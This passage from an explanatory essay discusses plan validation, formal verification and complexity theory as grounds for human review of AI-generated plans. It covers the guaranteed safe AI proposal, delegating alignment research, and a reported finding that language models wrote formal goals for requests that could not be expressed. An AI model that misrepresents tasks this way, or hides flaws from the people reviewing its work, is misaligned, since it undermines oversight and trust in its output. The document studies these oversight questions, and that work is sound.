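A plan can therefore fail even if the domain model describes the spacecraft correctly. Validation also assumes that the executor follows the plan faithfully and receives the observations the plan relies on.

*Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, by Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, reports that a model checker had found an error of the same form in another part of the software two years earlier. A model checker explores every order in which the parts of a program can interleave, including the unlikely ones that testing misses. More than 300 hours of system tests missed the error that occurred in flight, but soon after it occurred, a team using a newer tool found it without help from the people who had debugged it.

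In the earlier project, the team reduced about 3,000 lines of code to a 500-line model. Building the model took about twelve person-weeks, and a typical check took between half a second and twenty seconds. Every error they found in the model was also in the code. However, they had not proved that the model kept all the code's errors, so the code may have had others that were missing from the model.

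### Plans written in ordinary language

Most plans outside planning research are in ordinary language, so someone has to express the actions, starting state, goal and plan formally before a validator can check them. Language models can do this, but a mistranslation leaves the same kinds of gaps as a modeller's oversight. *UniDomain* (2025) describes a system that builds planning models for robots from recorded demonstrations. It attributes 53.4% of the system's planning failures to wrong starting states, caused by misidentified or mislocated objects. Another 33.3% came from missing actions or variables, and 13.3% from misread goals.

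The error rate of translations depends heavily on how much there is to translate. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) reports that more than 96% of language models' translations into PDDL on the Planetarium benchmark were well formed, but only 24.8% to 34.2% had the right meaning.

Translating only the goal is much easier. In *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026) gave six language models from 2025 a finished domain model, a list of objects and 90 goals written by employees of their company, Filuta AI. Half of the goals could not be expressed in the domain model, and the right response to these was to say so. The language models responded correctly to 92% to 96% of the goals, but each wrote a formal goal for two to four of the 45 that could not be expressed. This is worse than a refusal, because a validator can then confirm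 a plan for a goal the user did not ask for.

Solving the translated problem doesn't reliably expose such mistakes. *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (2026), however, states that planners and validators reliably expose undeclared objects, inconsistent variables and incomplete starting facts. This works when the mistake makes the problem malformed or unsolvable. But if a translator leaves *data-safe* out of the goal of the server move, the problem becomes easier. *Retire* alone is then a valid plan, and VAL will accept it.

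In *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026) tested a stricter procedure. It accepts a translation only if the file is well formed and fits the domain model, a planner finds a plan, VAL confirms the plan, and a language model acting as critic finds no mismatch with the original text. If any check fails, the translator gets feedback and up to two more attempts. They found that passing all these checks could still be a poor guide to whether a translation matched a trusted reference, including with the newer models GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7. Their comparison may overstate the errors, because in many domains it looked only at the translation's structure and could count a different but equally good version as a mismatch.

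Simulation errors can be a bigger problem than translation errors. *TESS* (2026) describes a planning system in which language models both translate the task and simulate actions. Replacing the translations with perfect ones raised the success rate by 2.0%, while replacing the simulations with perfect ones raised it by 10.5%.

Language models have also been unreliable at checking translations. *Text2World* (2025) reports a preliminary experiment in which a language model checked domain models for semantic errors and was right 55% of the time, little better than chance. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) found that a language model used as a judge caught obvious fabrications in logical translations but missed subtler changes, such as altered premises. That experiment covered only 303 problems and two models doing the translation.

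People can check a translation without learning PDDL. *Leveraging Pre-trained Large Language Models to Construct and Utilize World Models* (2023) proposes turning the formal model back into ordinary language so that users can look for factual errors. Users can also suggest a plan they believe should work. If the model blocks it at some step, the program shows them the unmet precondition in plain words. This helps users find preconditions the model shouldn't have. Missing preconditions are harder to find, because a reader has to notice an omission rather than a false statement.

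The goal is usually the shortest part to check. In one of the problem sets that Rosa and colleagues used, the average problem had 13.0 starting facts and 4.8 goal conditions. A person with little time could read the goal closely and look for omissions, such as the safety of the data.

### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes basing the safety of AI systems on proofs about explicit models. The approach has three parts: a world model, which describes how the AI system affects its environment; a safety specification, which defines acceptable effects; and a verifier, which produces a guarantee that the system meets the specification in the model. The guarantee can be an upper bound on the probability of a violation rather than a certainty.

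One argument for this approach is that reviewers who rely on their own judgment are also using a model, but a mental one that nobody else can inspect. An explicit model can contain the same mistakes, but other people can read and test it, and each correction improves every later check.

The world model need not be complete. Dalrymple and colleagues let the level of detail depend on the specification and on where people will use the system. They want the model to overapproximate where feasible, which means allowing more outcomes than can really occur. If the model allows *copy* to fail but it never does in reality, a plan that passes the check is still safe.

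A safety specification can also be less sensitive than a goal to gaps in the model. Suppose the specification is only that the company must never lose its data, and that *retire* can't go ahead until the technicians have confirmed a complete copy. An unknown password or a full disk may then stop the move, but neither destroys the data. The specification can therefore hold despite many missing preconditions, without anyone having to list them.

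It does not deal with missing side effects. If starting the new machine wipes a disk that both machines share, the company loses the data before the plan reaches *retire*. Dalrymple and colleagues require the model to cover all effects relevant to the specification, but a verifier that works only from the model cannot confirm that it does. A supporter could reply that the method should begin with settings that engineers understand well, such as software or isolated machinery. The Remote Agent work supports this reply, since its team could build their model from the program's code. But when a plan depends on how customers or competitors behave, there is no such code to build a model from.

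A model that overapproximates may also allow so many things to go wrong that no plan passes. Accepting a small probability of violation avoids this, but someone then has to justify the probabilities.

*Do LLMs Game Formalization?* raises the further difficulty for guaranteed safe AI that formal systems guarantee the validity of a proof but not the faithfulness of the translation behind it. A supporter could answer that a safety specification may be short enough for several people to check, and that it can be reused for many plans. The checkers would still have to agree on what counts as losing data, for example whether a copy that nobody can decrypt is safe.

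Doubt about the model also limits how much a strong guarantee is worth. The overall risk satisfies

P(violation) ≤ P(violation in the model) + P(the model is not right enough).

Suppose a verifier proves that a plan has at most a one-in-a-million chance of violating the specification, and the reviewers think there is a 1% chance that the model omits something that matters. They can then conclude only that the overall risk is at most about 1%. Tightening the proven bound to one in a billion would barely change that figure, but tests that lowered the reviewers' estimate of an omission to 0.5% would cut it in half.

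## Whether the gap between checking and finding supports human review

An AI system may produce plans that no person could have devised, and many proposals for supervising such systems rely on people being able to check the plans anyway. Jan Leike, an AI alignment researcher, states the underlying principle in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*: evaluation is easier than generation. An argument for human review based on this principle has four premises:

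1. Checking a plan is easier than finding one.
2. The difference is large enough to matter.
3. The reviewer can afford the check.
4. The check covers everything that matters about the plan.

The complexity of planning bears most directly on whether checking is easier than finding.

### Validation and plan existence side by side

The table compares validating a given plan with deciding whether a valid plan exists, either within a size limit written in unary or at any size. As before, the results apply when each action is easy to simulate.

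| Kind of plan | Validating a given plan | Existence within a size limit | Existence at any size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence of actions in a fully known world | in P | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Conformant | coNP-complete | Σ₂-complete | EXPSPACE-complete |
| Contingent, no loops, some facts hidden | coNP-complete | Σ₂-complete | 2-EXP-complete |
| Probability threshold, no loops | PP-complete | NPᴾᴾ-complete | EXP-complete if the agent sees everything, undecidable if it sees nothing |
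| Probability threshold, with loops | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete | as in the row above |
| Knowledge-based program, no loops | Π₂-complete | Σ₃-complete | 2-EXP-complete |
| Knowledge-based program, with loops | EXPSPACE-complete | EXPSPACE-complete | 2-EXP-complete |

Σ₃ contains questions of the form "is there an x such that for all y there is a z such that a quick test succeeds?" 2-EXP contains questions answerable in doubly exponential time, on the order of 2^(2ⁿ) steps.

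Goldsmith and colleagues point out that, in the size-limited results, if checking a plan is complete for a class C, finding one is typically complete for NPᶜ, the class of problems solvable by guessing an answer and then asking a question in C. This is because an algorithm can find a short plan by guessing one and checking it.

The conformant row shows what guessing a plan adds to the difficulty of checking one. In the proof that checking is coNP-complete, a plan was a series of remedies, each of which works only under certain hidden conditions. Suppose the technicians can also set switches that affect which remedies work, and the switches lock once they apply the first remedy. Checking a plan means deciding whether the remedies cover every combination of hidden conditions for one setting of the switches. Finding a plan means deciding whether there is any setting for which they do. Thirty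 switches have more than a billion settings, and checking the remedies under each one is an instance of a coNP-complete problem.

For a reviewer who receives plans short enough to store, the fairer comparison is between validating a plan and deciding whether one exists within a size limit. Without the limit, the gap looks much wider, but this is misleading because the plan's length counts as part of the input only in validation. Haslum and Jonsson show that a conformant plan for n variables never needs more than 2^(2ⁿ) steps, which is about four billion for five variables and more than 10³⁰⁸ for ten. A validator could check a plan of 10³⁰⁸ steps and still count as efficient for its input, although nobody could write the plan down.

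Rintanen's proof of EXPSPACE-hardness shows how a small model can require such a long plan. It translates a Turing machine with an exponentially long tape into a conformant planning problem. The model can't have a variable for every cell, so it stores the contents of just one, the watched cell, whose position is unknown at the start. Each action amounts to a claim about the machine, such as "it now reads a 1". If the claim is false for the cell under the head, the plan fails from the starting state in which that cell is watched. A valid plan must therefore simulate the whole computation correctly. For a tape with a billion cells, thirty variables can record the watched position, but the plan needs an action for every step the machine takes.

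Rintanen traces the other results for plans that must always succeed to two features, hidden facts and branching. Planning with neither is PSPACE-complete. If actions have uncertain outcomes but the agent sees everything, planning is EXP-complete, because the plan must include a good response to every outcome, as in a game against an opponent. Planning with both features is 2-EXP-complete. If every action has only one outcome, the complexity drops from EXP to PSPACE when the agent sees everything, and from 2-EXP to EXPSPACE when both features are present.

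The gap in the table is widest for fixed sequences of actions that must exceed some probability of success strictly between 0 and 1. Checking whether one sequence does so is PP-complete, but no algorithm can always decide whether such a sequence exists. A longer sequence may do slightly better than any shorter one, and there is no general way to calculate a length at which to stop looking.

### Where the gap closes or reverses

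For looping plans with a probability threshold, checking and finding are both PSPACE-complete. An algorithm that checks one plan in polynomial memory can also be used to find one, by checking every plan up to the size limit in turn and reusing the same memory. Goldsmith and colleagues prove hardness using a model with a single action, where the only plan worth considering is to repeat that action. Deciding whether any plan meets the threshold is then the same as checking whether that plan does.

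Two problems in the same class can take very different amounts of work. If there are a billion candidate plans, trying them all takes a billion times as long as checking one. Both problems are PSPACE-complete, but this means only that an algorithm can translate each into the other in polynomial time.

Lang and Zanuttini show how to turn the problem of validating a knowledge-based program into the problem of deciding whether a plan exists. Given any program, they build a planning problem whose only possible solution is that program, apart from harmless additions. A variable *ok* becomes false for good if the agent takes a physical action out of turn. If the agent performs a test out of turn, it learns the value of another variable, *secret*. The goal requires the agent to know that *ok* is true and not to know the value of *secret*. A plan for the new problem exists exactly when the original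 program is valid. When programs can contain loops, validation and plan existence are both EXPSPACE-complete.

Sometimes the best candidate is obvious. If a doctor only wants to answer a question and no test does any harm, running every test is at least as good as any other plan. The only difficulty is deciding whether the results are certain to answer the question. Lang and Zanuttini prove that deciding whether a working plan exists is coNP-complete in this case. If the doctor also wants to limit the number of tests, finding a plan becomes harder, Σ₂-complete.

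A planner can also close the gap by leaving some decisions unmade. Checking whether a partially ordered plan meets a probability threshold in its best order is as hard as finding a plan, because the reviewer has to search for that order.

Predicting what a set of events will do can be harder than planning. In the earlier example of six couriers, it was hard to work out whether the parcel could reach depot Z because the schedule fixed only part of their order. Someone who can choose the trips can find the shortest route on a map of the depots. Nebel and Bäckström prove that when a problem has one starting fact and every action replaces one fact with another, planning takes polynomial time, even if the plan must be as short as possible. Prediction is NP-hard under the same restrictions. They point out that a planner could produce the schedules that make prediction hard, but never would, because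 the solutions to these problems are simple sequences. Validation is also easy here, so this example doesn't show that checking a plan can be harder than finding one.

Validating a plan can be harder than finding one if the reviewer has to judge any plan a planner submits. If the model with the remedies also has an action, *set-u*, that achieves the goal immediately under all conditions, finding a valid plan is trivial. But a planner can still submit the long series of remedies, and deciding whether that plan is valid is as hard as before. Similarly, it is easy to write a program that stops, but no algorithm can decide for every program whether it stops.

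In this example, the reviewer can simply reject the long plan and carry out *set-u*. Likewise, a person who asks for a program that stops can send back any program that doesn't clearly stop. This works only when some valid plan is easy to confirm. In the original model, applying every remedy is the best plan available, so a reviewer who rejects it won't get a better one.

### The size of the gap and the reviewer's budget

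Suppose a conformant planning problem has sixty unknown facts and thirty actions, and a plan takes twenty steps. At a million simulations per second, simulating one plan from all 2⁶⁰ starting states takes about 36,500 years. Doing this for each of the 30²⁰ possible plans would take more than 10²⁹ times as long. The gap between checking and finding is enormous, but checking still takes far too long for a reviewer who has a day. A SAT solver might check the plan quickly, but that would depend on the problem's structure, not the size of the gap.

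Human review may also work without a gap between checking and finding. Planning a parcel's route and checking one both take little time, so it hardly matters which takes less. The reviewer needs a check that fits within the available time and computing power, and a gap doesn't guarantee that.

Even a check that takes polynomial time may be too slow for a person. A computer can simulate 10,000 steps almost instantly, but a person who spends ten seconds on each step needs about 28 hours. The number of plans also matters. If a person takes an hour to write a plan and five minutes to check one, reviewing plans instead of writing them saves more than nine-tenths of the work. But if an AI system submits a thousand plans a day, checking them takes about 83 hours, which requires eleven people working eight-hour days.

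### Less than full validation

A reviewer who can reject plans often doesn't need a procedure that settles every case. Leike gives the example of a code base written by a language model, which a person would struggle to evaluate because it might contain many subtle bugs. If a second model points out possible bugs, the person only has to decide whether each one is real, which is much easier than finding it.

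Human review works best for conformant plans and for contingent plans without loops, because the reviewer can confirm a fault by simulating one failing run. It works less well for probability thresholds, looping plans and knowledge-based programs, where one failing run may not prove the plan is faulty or may be too hard to check.

Confirming faults one at a time doesn't establish that none remain. The planner can repair each fault and resubmit the plan, but a repair may introduce a new fault or bring back an old one. For example, a medical test can avoid all false alarms by never reporting the disease, or avoid all missed cases by always reporting it, but avoiding both may be impossible. The process can prove the plan valid only if the critic is an exact validator.

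Sampling is another option when the reviewer can tolerate a small rate of failure, but it is of little use when one rare failure would be a disaster.

Restricting the form of plans can make the work easier for both the reviewer and the planner. If the reviewer accepts only conformant plans that pass the quick but incomplete check based on a list of known literals, deciding whether an acceptable plan of limited length exists is in NP rather than Σ₂-complete. Removing conditional effects from the model also helps the planner. Haslum and Jonsson show that if actions have neither conditional effects nor uncertain outcomes, deciding whether a conformant plan of any length exists falls from EXPSPACE-complete to PSPACE-complete.

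But a restriction can also make planning harder. When a probabilistic model lists every state, Goldsmith and colleagues report that finding a conditional plan of limited size is P-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems in P, while finding a fixed sequence of actions is NP-complete. The fixed sequence is harder to find because it can't respond to outcomes, so the same actions have to work reasonably well for all of them. A reviewer who insists on a simple list of actions may therefore make planning harder without making the plan much easier to check, since both kinds of plan are easy to evaluate in such a model.

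Reviewers can also leave checks to tools they trust. Subbarao Kambhampati, a planning researcher, advocates having language models propose plans and external validators check them. The model doesn't need to be reliable, because a sound validator rejects every invalid plan, but an unreliable model makes the search take longer. If one proposal in a thousand is valid, the validator checks about a thousand plans on average before accepting one. That takes about 17 minutes if each check takes a second, and about six weeks if each takes an hour.

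Eric Drexler's open agency proposal also separates the two roles, with some AI systems proposing plans and others assessing them. An assessor could have as much computing power as the planner and could run checks too long for any person to do. The people in charge then have to decide how far to trust the assessors. If two assessors each miss 10% of faults independently, together they miss 1%. But if they tend to miss the same faults, perhaps because they learned from the same data, the second may add nothing. Certificates avoid this problem when they are available.

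### What the check leaves out

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Jason Wei calls the difference between verifying and solving one of the most important ideas in AI, now that reinforcement learning works well across many kinds of tasks. His examples include sudoku, crossword puzzles, and a website like Instagram, which takes engineers years to code but can quickly be checked to see that it works properly.

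A completed sudoku grid contains everything needed to confirm that it is correct. A visitor to a website can easily confirm that a photo upload worked by seeing the photo appear. Confirming that a stranger can't read the visitor's private messages can be very hard, because it depends on everything a stranger might try. In planning terms, the visitor has seen one run succeed, whereas security requires every run to succeed.

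Researchers disagree about how often the properties that matter are easy to check. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth describes his disagreement with Paul Christiano, a co-author of the original debate proposal. By Wentworth's account, Christiano thinks verifying solutions is generally easy, and therefore expects people to be able to delegate much of AI alignment research to AI systems, which could in turn delegate parts of it to other systems.

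Wentworth thinks delegation usually fails in ways the buyer doesn't notice. He says that if he picked a random item in his house, such as his keyboard, water bottle or refrigerator, and researched it in depth, he would usually find a flaw that makes his life worse and that he would have paid to avoid. Buyers don't know to look for these flaws, so manufacturers have little reason to fix them. He expects research outsourced to AI systems to have hidden flaws for the same reason. If work is delegated repeatedly and each handover has a 5% chance of introducing an unnoticed flaw, a chain of ten handovers has about a 40% chance of introducing at least one.

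Christiano's defenders can reply that verification may be hard and still be easier than generation. A buyer who misses a flaw in a refrigerator would probably have built a much worse one. One commenter on Wentworth's post adds that when he looks more closely at popular products, he usually finds clever features he hadn't noticed. This reply supports buying refrigerators instead of building them, but it gives less support to human review, which is supposed to catch flaws as well as save work.

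Reviewing a scientific paper takes much less work than writing one, and investigators often uncover fraud with a fraction of the effort that went into it. These examples seem to support human review, but a critic can answer that reviewers and investigators don't have to catch everything. If missing one error were fatal, few people would feel competent to review papers, though few would feel competent to write them under that rule either. An author who wants to deceive has an advantage, since the author can hide a flaw in one place while the reviewer has to examine the whole paper.

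People also disagree about whether complexity theory applies at all. Commenters on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* discuss the problem of choosing the refrigerator that best serves one's own long-term values. One argues that this problem isn't in NP, because nobody could write down a formula that is satisfiable exactly when a given refrigerator is the best choice. Another objects that it isn't a computational problem. Counting the satisfying assignments of a formula is hard, but a short program can do it given enough time, whereas nobody can describe a program for choosing the refrigerator.

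The objection is right about what the classes mean. A label such as "coNP-complete" applies only once someone has written down a model and a goal, so it doesn't measure how hard it is to write the right goal. A formal proof wouldn't be enough for the buyer either, because the buyer would still have to judge whether its assumptions about their values were correct. One commenter similarly argues that writing a formal statement of what a program should do can take as much work as writing the program, and possibly more.

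Seeing the result doesn't always make up for an incomplete check. In another example from the same discussion, a hundred workers each make one part of an expensive product that works only if every part is right. If the product fails, the worker who built one of the connectors still can't tell whether that part was at fault. A validator with a domain model can identify the step at which a plan fails, but after a real failure, people may need an expensive investigation to find the cause, and they may not be able to repeat the attempt.

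Some commenters think delegation can work despite these difficulties. One suggests requiring AI systems to supply proofs, and would therefore delegate theoretical work more readily than experiments. Another proposes that an overseer who knows how likely an AI system is to be misaligned should give it only tasks whose results are especially easy to verify, and should approve a plan only if its expected value is positive. Wentworth thinks there is a significant chance that people will successfully outsource most alignment work, although he doesn't expect this kind of delegation to usually work.

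Under the expected-value rule, how reliable the check must be depends on the stakes. Suppose a good plan gains one unit and an approved bad plan loses a thousand. Approving plans is then worthwhile only if fewer than one in 1,001 of the approved plans is bad. A quick look may be enough for a purchase that the buyer can return, but even a check that catches 99% of bad plans may not be enough when the plan is irreversible.
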